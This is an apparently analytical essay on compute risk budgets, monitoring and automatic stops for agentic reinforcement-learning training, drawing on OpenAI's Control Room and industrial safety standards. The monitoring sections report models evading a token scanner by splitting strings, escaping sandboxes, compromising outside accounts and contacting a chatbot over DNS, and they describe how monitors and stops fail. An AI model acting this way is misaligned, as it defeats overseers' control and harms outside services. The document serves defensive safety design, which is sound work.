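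Halving the hazard rate lets the laboratory add run C, but the total risk is then still 10⁻³ because the laboratory has used the whole benefit of its better safeguards to do more training. Koessler and colleagues describe a common remedy in other industries, which is to set two risk levels. Risk above the upper level is unacceptable. Between the two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The laboratory could keep 10⁻³ as its upper level and set a lower one at 10⁻⁴. Between these levels, it would have to adopt any reasonably cheap safeguard, even if all its runs already fit within the budget.

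### Sharing the allowance among runs

A single total in FLOP works only if every run has the same hazard rate. Suppose better isolation is available only for run C and halves its rate. Run C then uses 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the tolerance, run A 4 × 10⁻⁴ and run B 6 × 10⁻⁴. A and C now fit within the tolerance together, although they need 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but B and C do not. The machines can account for the difference in rates by multiplying each run's FLOP by a weight that people set in advance, here 0.5 for run C and 1 for the others.

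The plan also needs some slack. If the agents' attempts are 10% longer than expected, runs A and B will need about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and B will stop when it is 85% complete. The laboratory could hold back part of the allowance for overruns, or plan smaller runs.

Letting unused allowance expire each quarter would be safer than letting a team carry it into the next. Carrying it over would keep the nominal yearly total the same, but next quarter's models will probably be more capable, so the old hazard rate may no longer apply.

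### Which threshold should decide

Koessler and colleagues would not let a risk estimate alone decide whether a run goes ahead. They separate three kinds of threshold according to what each measures:

| Threshold | What it measures | What they would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used to train the model | A first filter, to select models for closer study and early precautions |
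| Capability | What the model can do | The main trigger for more safeguards, including a pause |
| Risk | Estimated likelihood and severity of harm | Helping to set capability thresholds, and informing individual decisions |

Because the measure closest to harm is also the hardest to obtain, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, then work out which capabilities would exceed that level under given safeguards. The company then makes its decisions by testing for those capabilities. American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way when they decide which safety measures to require. Without a common measure of risk, a company could easily end up with much stricter limits on one danger than on another.

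Koessler and colleagues add that fixing the acceptable risk in advance prevents managers from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. The drawback is that this puts more pressure on the estimate. They suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate different stages of an accident so that no one assessor controls the result.

Developers mostly base their limits on capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies and finds that nine include capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development. xAI, the developer of Grok, sets numerical limits on test scores. For example, a model it releases must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but this score doesn't measure how likely people are to be harmed.

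A compute budget with an automatic stop seems to conflict with Koessler and colleagues' advice, because a count of FLOP decides when a run ends. The conflict is fairly small if the budget can stop runs but not authorise them. A model that passed a capability threshold would then still need stronger safeguards, even if compute remained in the budget. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that a company that exceeds a risk threshold might need permission from its board or a regulator, or have to carry out more tests. Exhausting a compute budget could have the same consequences.

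### Splitting one budget by source of risk

A company could also divide its risk tolerance among the sources of risk. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes software that does this for AI systems already in use, but doesn't apply it to training runs. It defines risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. On this measure, a 10⁻³ chance of $10 million in damage counts the same as a 10⁻⁴ chance of $100 million, whereas the laboratory's budget counts all damage above $10 million equally.

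One proposal splits the total risk allowance into separate limits for data, hardware and models. With limits of 4, 3 and 3 units, a system that scored 5, 1 and 1 would be within the total of 10 but would break the limit for data. Because nobody can observe these risks directly, the software predicts how the AI system will behave, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the difference to update its ratings of the three sources. It then restricts whichever source seems responsible.

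Banerjee and Raju have not tested CENTRY experimentally. They work through one example with assumed numbers, in which an AI assistant tells a doctor that two medicines need no special review when taken together. CENTRY had assigned a 4% probability to such a confident, unsourced answer. It rates the data source at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, while hardware and the model stay well within their limits of 0.2. It therefore turns off an unreliable source of information and requires two approved sources to agree. The predicted rating for data then falls to 0.02. The example shows how the calculation works but is not evidence that the ratings would be accurate.

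Their mathematical guarantees don't remove the problem either. One guarantee is that the probability of the true risk being too high is at most the probability that the rating exceeds its limit plus the probability that the rating is within its limit while the true risk is too high. Someone still has to estimate the second probability without ever seeing the true risk.

Adding up shares also works less well for accidents that require several things to go wrong. A serious break-out requires an escape attempt, a failure of isolation and a failure to respond in time, so the probabilities multiply. Halving any one of them halves the whole risk, and there is no natural way to divide the risk among them. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their split is a bookkeeping device that doesn't show what caused the risk. For training, dividing the tolerance among runs seems better, since the risks of separate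 runs approximately add.

### Can anyone know these probabilities?

The most serious objection to a risk budget is that the hazard rate is unknown and perhaps unknowable. Koessler and colleagues consider this the main argument against risk thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail, and the worst accidents may be of kinds no one has thought of. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about likely attackers and weak points in society. Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still describe a lack of stable scientific consensus.

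Experience alone can't settle the question, as the 3/n rule for clean trials has already suggested. The rule comes from a short calculation. If each run has a probability p of causing a serious break-out, the chance that n independent runs all pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

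When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. At the original hazard rate, run C carries a risk of 10⁻³. Confirming a risk that low would take 3,000 clean runs, or 750 years at the one such run a quarter that the budget allows. Even a laboratory whose true rate was exactly 10⁻³ would have only a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without an accident. A full year of clean runs at three a quarter rules out only rates above about 22% per run.

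One reply from defenders of risk budgets is to publish a range instead of a single figure and to budget for the average, as in the last row of the table of allowances. The range shows the uncertainty, but the budget then depends heavily on how likely the experts think the worst case is.

A better reply, at least in my laboratory example, is to collect data on the smaller events that precede an accident. Koessler and colleagues recommend recording near misses and small-scale harm. The rule of three requires much less data when applied to each stage separately. If testers make 150 independent attempts to escape and all of them fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 50 would succeed. If staff stop 60 staged break-ins in time, their failure rate is probably below one in 20. If monitors see no serious attempt in 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, the true average number of attempts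 for that much compute is probably below three. Together, these bounds imply a risk of at most about 3 × 10⁻³ for a full quarter's training, with at least 85% confidence that all three hold. That is three times the tolerance, but the laboratory could establish this bound in months.

The weakness is that the tests must resemble real break-ins. The testers have to be as inventive as the agents, the staged break-ins have to be able to get through the isolation, and the monitors have to notice the attempts. A new model could make all the results out of date.

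Expert judgment is less reliable than good data, but it can fill some of the gaps. A company that starts a run without an estimate still accepts some level of risk. Writing an estimate down at least lets others challenge it.

A laboratory can also avoid estimating absolute risk by using a relative budget. It might allow itself 50 units a quarter, where one unit is 10²³ FLOP of training with today's model and safeguards. If evaluators judge that a new model is twice as dangerous per FLOP, each 10²³ FLOP uses two units and the quarterly allowance falls to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Comparing two models is easier than estimating the chance of disaster, but it doesn't establish whether the starting level was safe. If today's training is already far too dangerous, a relative budget will let that level of danger continue.

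These replies make risk estimates useful for comparing runs and finding weak safeguards, but they are far from proving that a laboratory has kept its risk below one in a thousand.

### Growing in steps

A developer can also limit how far training goes beyond what it has already tested, which doesn't require estimating any probabilities. It trains up to a set amount of compute, tests the model for dangerous capabilities, and continues only if the results are acceptable. This method relies on danger growing gradually enough for tests at one step to give warning before the next.

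According to the online commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to keep track of later training. Under a looser 2024 revision, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or effective compute had grown more than fourfold since the last full assessment, and would carry out a new one if so. The commentary objects that "routinely" sets no deadline, and would have preferred a full assessment at least every six months.

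Anthropic has since replaced that policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. The new policy centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for the company's safety work, and on Risk Reports, with provisions for publication and external review. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps both. A report can cover dangers that a compute interval would miss, but it is much harder to turn into an automatic stop, because a machine can't check whether the report's reasoning is sound.

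Other policies still use intervals. METR quotes the South Korean company Naver's goal of testing its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. Compute is one possible indicator of that increase. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for lighter tests at set points, which a developer may define by time, training compute or several other measures.

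A longer interval between tests lets larger runs finish without being tested. If the example laboratory has tested a model after run A, at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fourfold interval puts the next test at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so runs B and C would both finish without another test. A twofold interval would stop run C for tests at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when it was four-fifths complete.

Which compute the interval counts matters just as much. Suppose that pretraining the laboratory's model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding run C brings the total to 11 × 10²⁴, only 1.8 times as much, so even a rule that requires a test at every doubling would not require one here if it counted all of the model's compute together. For hazardous RL, the laboratory needs to count RL compute separately or add tests at fixed times, as Anthropic's first policy did.

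Steps, like a cap on single runs, do not limit total compute use. The example cluster could do run C about 60 times in a quarter, and at the original hazard rate those runs would together carry roughly a 6% chance of a serious break-out. A laboratory would therefore need a budget as well as steps.

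## Metering compute and watching for danger during a run

To stop a run at its budget limit, a laboratory has to know how much compute the run has used. It also has to know whether the agents are doing anything dangerous, because an agent could break out with 90% of the budget left. Counting compute is mostly bookkeeping, but detecting danger is much harder because it means finding a few bad actions among millions of harmless ones.

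### Counting compute

One RL run consists of many programs, any of which may restart after a hardware failure. To add up their compute, the laboratory has to label every program with the run it belongs to and the budget it draws on.

Raj explains that each OpenAI research job requests a unique ID from Control Room, the company's system for stopping such jobs, and sends the ID with every request for model output. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is acceptably safe). According to CIOL, one ID can cover several models. OpenAI could use these IDs as a partial compute meter by recording the tokens each model generates under an ID and multiplying them by 2 FLOP per parameter.

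Measuring the compute for adjusting the weights, three-quarters of the total in run A, requires a different record. A cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, logs how many chips each job held and for how long. Multiplying chip-hours by the speed of a chip gives FLOP. Suppose the example laboratory's chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieve 40% of that in practice, a figure called utilisation. One chip then does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, and the quarterly allowance of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP equals about 3.5 million chip-hours.

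If engineers improve the software during a quarter and raise utilisation to 50%, the same 3.5 million chip-hours will deliver 6.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 25% more than the budget allows. The laboratory can avoid this error by measuring utilisation on the chips every few minutes. It could also assume that every chip always runs at its peak, which would never undercount but would stop the work after only 40% of the allowance had been used. The peak depends on the number format, as many chips work about twice as fast when each number takes up half as many bits.

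Both counts, from tokens and from chip-hours, are worth keeping. They will seldom match exactly, because agents leave chips idle while waiting for their tools and the token formula omits some of the extra compute that long attempts need. A steady difference is harmless, but a sudden increase may mean that a job is doing work its label doesn't cover.

### How often to read the meter

At full speed, the example cluster uses its entire 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP budget in about 35 hours. Suppose the laboratory reads its meter once a day, and one reading comes just before the budget runs out. The run will continue for another 24 hours and overshoot the budget by 69%.

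| Time between readings | Compute used in that time (FLOP) | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 69% |
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ | 2.9% |
| 30 minutes | 7.2 × 10²² | 1.4% |
| 35 seconds | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.03% |

The last row uses the longest time that Control Room takes to cut off a job. At the hazard rate behind the allowance, a 69% overshoot would raise the quarter's risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.7 in 1,000. If hazardous runs used only a tenth of the cluster's chips, daily metering would allow an overshoot of at most 7%.

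A laboratory can prevent overshoot altogether by making each job reserve compute in advance. Before every interval, the scheduler checks whether the remaining budget covers the most that the job could use before the next reading, and stops the job if it doesn't. Some of the budget may go unused, however. With daily readings, the cluster would use 69% of the budget on the first day and then stop, because the remaining 31% wouldn't cover a second day. With 30-minute readings, at most 1.4% would be left over.

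### Work that escapes the count

The example budget is about 1.6% of the compute the cluster can deliver in a quarter, so a small gap in the labelling could leave as much hazardous training uncounted as the budget permits. The accounting rules below are proposals and don't describe any company's practice.

Splitting a large run into smaller jobs doesn't help a team evade a budget if every job is labeled correctly, but it can evade a threshold or cap that applies to single runs. With a threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, run C would trigger tests. If the team split it into two jobs of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the second continuing from the saved state of the first, neither job would trigger them. To prevent this, all the hazardous compute used to reach a saved state should count toward the total for any job that starts from it. Exemptions for small experiments also need an overall limit. If jobs below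 10²² FLOP didn't count, 500 of them could use as much compute as the entire budget.

Relabelling is harder to prevent, because a team could describe an RL run as an ordinary research job, such as an evaluation or data processing. The laboratory should therefore classify jobs by facts that software can check: which model the job loads, whether the model can use tools, and whether the job changes any weights. A job that trains a frontier model with tools would count as hazardous RL whatever the team called it, unless someone outside the team exempted it. An evaluation with tools would draw on the share of the risk tolerance set aside for evaluations.

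A lot of agent activity happens outside both training and evaluation. In a post about its use of AI in research, OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference (running a model to produce output) at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. A developer can therefore meter usage by person. A budget that covered only formal training runs would probably miss much of the work done by agents with tools.

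The output of that work, or of an earlier run, may later become training data. Suppose the laboratory keeps the 50 million attempts from run A, picks the best tenth and trains another model of the same size on them. Training takes only 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 7.5% of run A's total, yet the new model might acquire many of the same skills. Two rules would cover this case:

- The budget should charge for attempts with tools when they happen, even if nobody plans to train on them, because that is when an agent can do damage. Attempts that the training program discards or repeats after a crash count too.
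- Each dataset should carry a record of the compute that produced it. Charging that compute to the budget again would count the same actions twice, but evaluators need the figure when they estimate how dangerous the new model is.

Finally, some work may have no label. The laboratory can find it by comparing the total for all labelled jobs with the total activity of its chips, and can treat any remainder as hazardous until someone explains it. An unexplained 2% of the cluster's capacity would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a quarter, more than the whole budget. In a related check, OpenAI continually looks for anyone running models outside Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A company's own checks would still miss a cluster that a team had rented elsewhere. To find that, an auditor would need records from the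 cloud provider or the chips.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

Even perfect compute records would not show what an agent is doing, and checking each of its actions separately isn't enough either. In a case OpenAI described in July 2026, a scanner blocked a model from using an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the string into two fragments, disguised them, and rejoined them while its program was running, so the complete string never reached the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, meaning everything the model has done in one attempt at a task.

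In August OpenAI announced a broader system for its research. It had previously concentrated on frontier RL runs and internal use of its frontier models, and had not monitored all other work with tools. OpenAI described the new system in stages:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and flag possible problems.
2. Automated investigators, which use more and more compute as a case escalates, examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They search for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
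3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity, which may be some time after the agent acts. The alert rule then gives staff another 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alarm. Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour could pass between detection and a pause. In that hour, the example cluster would use only 2.9% of its budget, but at run A's pace its agents would make about 3.6 million more attempts, so the delay could be far too long for containment.

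The August rules covered all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They also covered all other inference with tools for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, because the company had decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The rules did not cover training without tools.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, with large differences between types of work. In run A, generating the attempts takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP, so monitoring at that rate would add 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of the run's total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost. A laboratory should not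 count monitoring against its hazardous budget, because a team could then get more training by monitoring less.

The stages keep this cost down. Checking every output with a comparably capable model could double the cost of inference, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers from January 2026. Classifiers that inspect internal activity add almost nothing to the cost, because the model has already computed that activity to produce its output.

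By late October OpenAI had revised the design. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out four layers, from the classifiers, which use little compute, up to a detailed automated investigation. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier RL runs now skip the classifiers and go straight to a reviewer, another AI model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. The 20% estimate from August may therefore no longer hold for these runs, which matter most here.

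The reviewer checks an RL run at the end of each of the agent's turns, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. In an incident before July, a model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Checks every 30 minutes would have given the reviewer at least one chance to catch the attempt before it succeeded.

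OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the work that the classifiers check but don't flag. This is a good way to discover misbehaviour that keeps happening. If the classifiers missed 100 similar cases, there would be a 99% chance that at least one reached the reviewer. A single missed case would have only a 5% chance of being sampled, so random sampling offers little protection against a rare disaster.

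When the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to test its conclusions. On sensitive work, another layer compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a human, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. The logs are useful because they don't depend on the model's reasoning, which Fortune notes is not always an accurate guide to its goals. OpenAI also reports that its newer models are harder to monitor, with GPT-6 Astra harder than GPT-5.6 Sol.

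There is some evidence that the system works. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running during the July evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. When it later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour, its current monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, Hugging Face's systems were not breached until more than 30 hours later. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check of this reconstruction. The test was also fairly easy, since OpenAI expanded the monitors in response to the same incident.

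A live case in September is more convincing. A model in training contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop then failed. One detection also doesn't show how many violations the monitors miss.

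### Why most alarms would be false

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a laboratory monitors one million trajectories a day. One in ten million contains a real violation, and the monitor detects 90% of these. It also raises a false alarm for one harmless trajectory in 100,000, a rate of 10⁻⁵. On an average day:

False alarms = 10⁶ × 10⁻⁵ = 10

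Real alarms = 10⁶ × 10⁻⁷ × 0.9 = 0.09

Share of alarms that are real = 0.09 ÷ 10.09 ≈ 0.9%

Over 100 days, staff would deal with about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones, and the monitor would miss one violation. After dismissing a hundred false alarms in a row, staff could easily dismiss a real one.

A false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ may be optimistic for a single monitor. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude checks its own conversations for misuse by customers. With a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful. A 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless trajectories. The comparison is loose, because customer misuse is probably much more common than break-outs in training, which makes a 1% rate easier to tolerate. OpenAI's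 own rate is unknown, and CIOL notes that the company has not said how many false alerts have led to interventions.

If every alarm stopped the whole run, the laboratory would have about ten stops a day, nearly all for false alarms. At half an hour each, the stops would take up five hours of training time a day. Managers would soon want to make the monitor less sensitive or turn off the automatic stop.

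It would be better to make small stops easy and large ones harder. A machine could end any single trajectory that raises an alarm, since losing ten attempts in a million costs almost nothing. To stop the whole run, it could require a second check to confirm the alarm. Suppose the second check wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms and correctly confirms 95% of real ones:

| | One check | Two checks |
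|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 10 | 0.1 |
| Real alarms per day | 0.09 | 0.086 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 46% |
| Share of real violations missed | 10% | 14.5% |

The run would now stop about once every five days, and nearly half of the stops would be justified. That seems good enough to let a machine stop the run without waiting for a human, although the system would miss a few more violations. The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both are AI models reading the same misleading explanation. Network logs would make a better second check than another reading of the transcript.

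Larger runs need lower error rates. Run A makes 50 million attempts in about 14 hours, so a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ would produce 500 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds. Five would remain after the second check. If a laboratory scales up its training without improving its monitors, automatic stops will become more disruptive.

Several alarms close together are stronger evidence than one. With ten false alarms a day at random times, three or more would fall in the same ten-minute period only about once in four months. Agents that exchange messages, as they did in July, might well break rules in bursts, so the laboratory could let a burst of alarms stop the run. A faulty training environment could also set off many false alarms at once, but the fault would itself be a good reason to interrupt training.

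A connection from an isolated cluster to the internet needs no such statistics, because it violates a clear boundary that harmless training should never cross. Other warning signs are slow changes across a run. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks how flags change over the steps of RL training and uses this when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. A trend like the rise in unauthorised messaging before the July attack can justify a pause even if no single trajectory would.

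All of these rules depend on knowing the monitor's error rates. False alarms are easy to count because staff review every alarm, but the detection rate is much harder to measure. With one real violation every ten days, there would be only about 36 examples in a year, and staff might never learn of the ones the monitor missed. To measure the detection rate, the laboratory would therefore have to plant simulated violations in its training traffic. If the monitor caught 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for violations of that kind would probably be between about 83% and 94%.

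## Automatic stops: how an interlock for a training cluster works

OpenAI's monitors caught a model contacting an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026. The run should have stopped automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. At run A's pace, the agents in the example laboratory would make about 9 million attempts in that time.

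### Sensor, logic and actuator

An interlock has three parts. A sensor measures something, decision logic compares the measurement with a rule, and an actuator carries out the stop. In a chemical plant these could be a pressure gauge, a small dedicated computer and a valve. A training cluster needs different parts for the two jobs of enforcing a budget and containing a break-out:

| Part | Enforcing the budget | Containing a break-out |
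|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The meter that adds up each run's FLOP | Behaviour monitors and network logs |
| Decision logic | A program that checks whether the total has reached 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A program that checks whether an alert matches a stop rule, such as any connection to the internet |
| Actuator | The scheduler, which takes the chips away from the job | The systems that supply model output and network access |

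If any part fails, the run continues. When each part's failure probability is small, the probability that the whole chain fails is roughly their sum, so a laboratory gains little by perfecting its actuator if its monitors miss one violation in ten. Budget limits are easier to enforce reliably because the sensor only has to count the compute used.

### Where to cut a run off

A stop can act at several places in a cluster, and most of them leave something running.

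| Place | What the stop does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Takes the job's chips away | Doesn't reach jobs that someone started outside the scheduler |
| Model output | Denies the job any more text from the model | Weight adjustment and other programs may continue |
| Network | Blocks the job's connections | Has to cover every route out, and the agents keep working inside |
| Credentials | Cancels the job's passwords and access keys | Doesn't stop any computation |
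| Power | Cuts electricity to the machines | Destroys unsaved work and may stop other jobs and the logs |

The scheduler is the natural place to enforce a budget, because it controls the chips that do both the generation and the weight adjustment. If an agent breaks out, cutting off model output is probably the best first step. As long as the weights are still in the laboratory's cluster, the agent can't choose its next action without that output, even if it has already entered another company's systems. The cutoff would also soon leave weight adjustment with no new attempts to learn from. However, any program the agent has left running elsewhere would continue.

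OpenAI designed Control Room to act on model output, partly for reliability. Raj reports that the company considers the code of individual research jobs unsuitable for critical protections, because many teams write it and it changes often. All requests for model output pass through a few uniform pieces of software. OpenAI says that just after the July attack it had also paused the output of frontier models for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

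Network controls are a useful second barrier, but they are hard to make complete. In August OpenAI announced controls that should keep a job off the internet even if an agent compromised that job or a service it relied on. A month later, a gap in DNS filtering still let a model reach the internet.

Cancelling credentials works only for accounts that the laboratory controls. The July attack involved compromised accounts at four outside services, which OpenAI couldn't have closed on its own. It has since reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active when nobody needs them, so an agent should find fewer to steal.

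Cutting the power doesn't depend on software that an agent may have altered. But it erases the machines' memory, which investigators may want, so it makes sense as a last resort.

### A command to stop or a permission to continue

The simplest way to stop a job is to send it a command, but this works only if every machine receives the command. Suppose the example cluster's 100,000 chips sit in 12,500 machines, and each machine has a one in 10,000 chance of missing the command because of a crash or a broken connection. The chance that at least one machine keeps running is then 71%.

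The alternative is a permission that expires. Each machine has permission to work for, say, 30 seconds, and a central service renews it every 10 seconds. To stop the job, the service stops renewing. A machine also stops if it loses contact with the service, and the whole job stops if the service crashes. Engineers call this design fail-safe because the most likely faults lead to a stop.

Control Room works partly in this way, since a job gets no model output unless the system confirms its authorisation. The Insider reports that in November the block on output during a Control Room failure covered research on frontier models and was due to cover other research within days. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system stores recent permissions briefly to cope with the number of requests.

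Longer permissions reduce false stops but delay real ones. In 35 hours of training, the laboratory's machines would renew their permissions about 156 million times. If one renewal in 1,000 fails at random, the probability of three failures in a row is one in a billion, which gives about a 14% chance of at least one false stop during the run. A 60-second permission would lapse only after six failures in a row, making this risk negligible. Real network faults tend to come in clusters, though, so an outage of a minute or two would still stop everything.

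OpenAI is trying to reduce its delay to zero. That would let it stop agents sooner, but even a momentary failure of Control Room would then interrupt research. This tradeoff seems reasonable for tool-using RL runs, since the lab can resume them from a saved state.

An expiring permission can still fail dangerously if the "permitted" signal gets stuck. A software bug might keep an old permission active, or a broken monitor might report no violations because it has stopped reading anything. The laboratory can guard against this by requiring the monitors to prove regularly that they work, for example by correctly flagging a planted violation. An agent might also try to forge a permission, so the service should sign each one with a secret key stored outside the cluster.

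### A ladder of stops for the example laboratory

Exhausting a budget and breaching a security boundary call for different responses. The example laboratory has an allowance of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and plans to do run A and then run B. It could use three levels:

| Trigger | Automatic response | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the budget, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Warning to staff | Comes two-thirds of the way through run B, with about 7 hours of full-speed training left |
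| 100% of the budget | Hold at the next saved state | With a saved state every 30 minutes, the run exceeds the budget by at most 1.4% |
| Breach of a security boundary | Immediate stop | The run loses up to 30 minutes of work |

The warning gives staff time to shorten the run or ask for more compute before the interlock stops it. Without a warning, they would have to decide after the stop, with the run nearly complete and expensive chips idle.

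When a run reaches 100% of its budget, the interlock can wait until the run next saves its state before stopping it. This is safe enough because the risk doesn't jump at that point. At the estimated hazard rate, overshooting the budget by 1.4% adds 0.000014 to a tolerated risk of 0.001.

After a breach, the old hazard rate no longer applies. In 30 minutes the agents would make about 1.8 million more attempts, and some might use the route out of the cluster they had just found. The machines should therefore cut off model output and network access at once, even though unsaved work will be lost. They should keep power on long enough to copy the logs and memory so that staff can find out what the agents did.

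The laboratory also needs a rule for missing information. If the compute meter stops reporting, the scheduler can treat the budget as spent and hold the run at its next saved state. If the boundary monitor stops reporting, the run should stop within a minute or so, because half an hour is too long to wait.

A lower level can act on a single session. For example, the whole-trajectory monitor that OpenAI described in July can pause a session and alert the user. This interrupts one task rather than a whole training run, so the company can let the monitor act on weaker evidence.

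### How often an interlock fails when needed

Chemical plants and refineries have relied on automatic shutdowns for decades, and their engineers have standard ways to estimate how often one will fail. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. The arithmetic also works fairly well for AI training, though neither standard covers it.

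The central quantity is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* defines it both as the average probability that a safety function can't respond when needed and as the share of a test interval during which the function is out of order. It doesn't depend on how often the function is actually needed.

Suppose that one channel, a complete chain of sensor, logic and actuator, breaks without anyone noticing at a rate of λ times a year, and staff test and repair it every T years. Just after a test, the channel works. After a time t, the probability that it has broken is about λt. This rises steadily from zero to λT before the next test, so its average is half the final value:

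Failure on demand, one channel ≈ λT ÷ 2

With 0.1 dangerous failures a year and yearly tests, this gives 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%.

A plant can instead install three channels and stop when any two call for it. This two-out-of-three arrangement fails only if at least two channels are broken at once. For any one pair, the probability that both are broken at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)² ÷ 3 over the interval. There are three possible pairs, so:

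Failure on demand, two out of three ≈ 3 × (λT)² ÷ 3 = (λT)²

The result is 0.1², or 1%. Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* explains the standard's version, which uses average durations. The first hidden failure lasts T/2 on average and the second T/3. Multiplying 6λ² by T/2 and T/3 also gives (λT)².

This assumes that the channels break independently. In practice one bad software update or one stolen administrator password could disable all three. Engineers allow for this by assigning a fraction β of failures to shared causes:

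Failure on demand ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT ÷ 2

If β is 10%, the two terms are 0.81% and 0.5%, and the total is about 1.3%. The full formulas in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) also include repair times and failures that built-in diagnostics detect. They reduce to the formula above if repairs are instant and the diagnostics detect nothing.

The next table also covers a two-channel design in which either channel can stop the run. It assumes a 10% shared-cause fraction for every design with more than one channel.

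| Arrangement | Failure on demand, yearly tests | Failure on demand, monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 0.42% |
| Two channels, either can stop the run | 0.77% | 0.044% |
| Three channels, any two can stop the run | 1.3% | 0.047% |

Testing a single channel every month is better than installing three and testing them once a year. Frequent testing should also be much cheaper for a computing cluster than for a refinery, where checking a valve may require shutting down the plant. With monthly tests, shared causes account for nearly 90% of the remaining failures in the three-channel design, so adding a fourth similar channel would barely reduce failures.

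The laboratory set its hazard rate by assuming that staff and software fail to stop one in 20 of the agents that get through the cluster's isolation. A single channel tested yearly would fail that often even with perfect monitors. If the laboratory can't show that its stop is more reliable than this, it should raise its hazard rate and accept a smaller allowance.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions that act only occasionally into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers failure probabilities from 1% to 10%, and each higher level is ten times stricter. By this measure alone, three channels reach level 1 if tested yearly and level 3 if tested monthly. The standard also has other requirements, including rules for developing the software.

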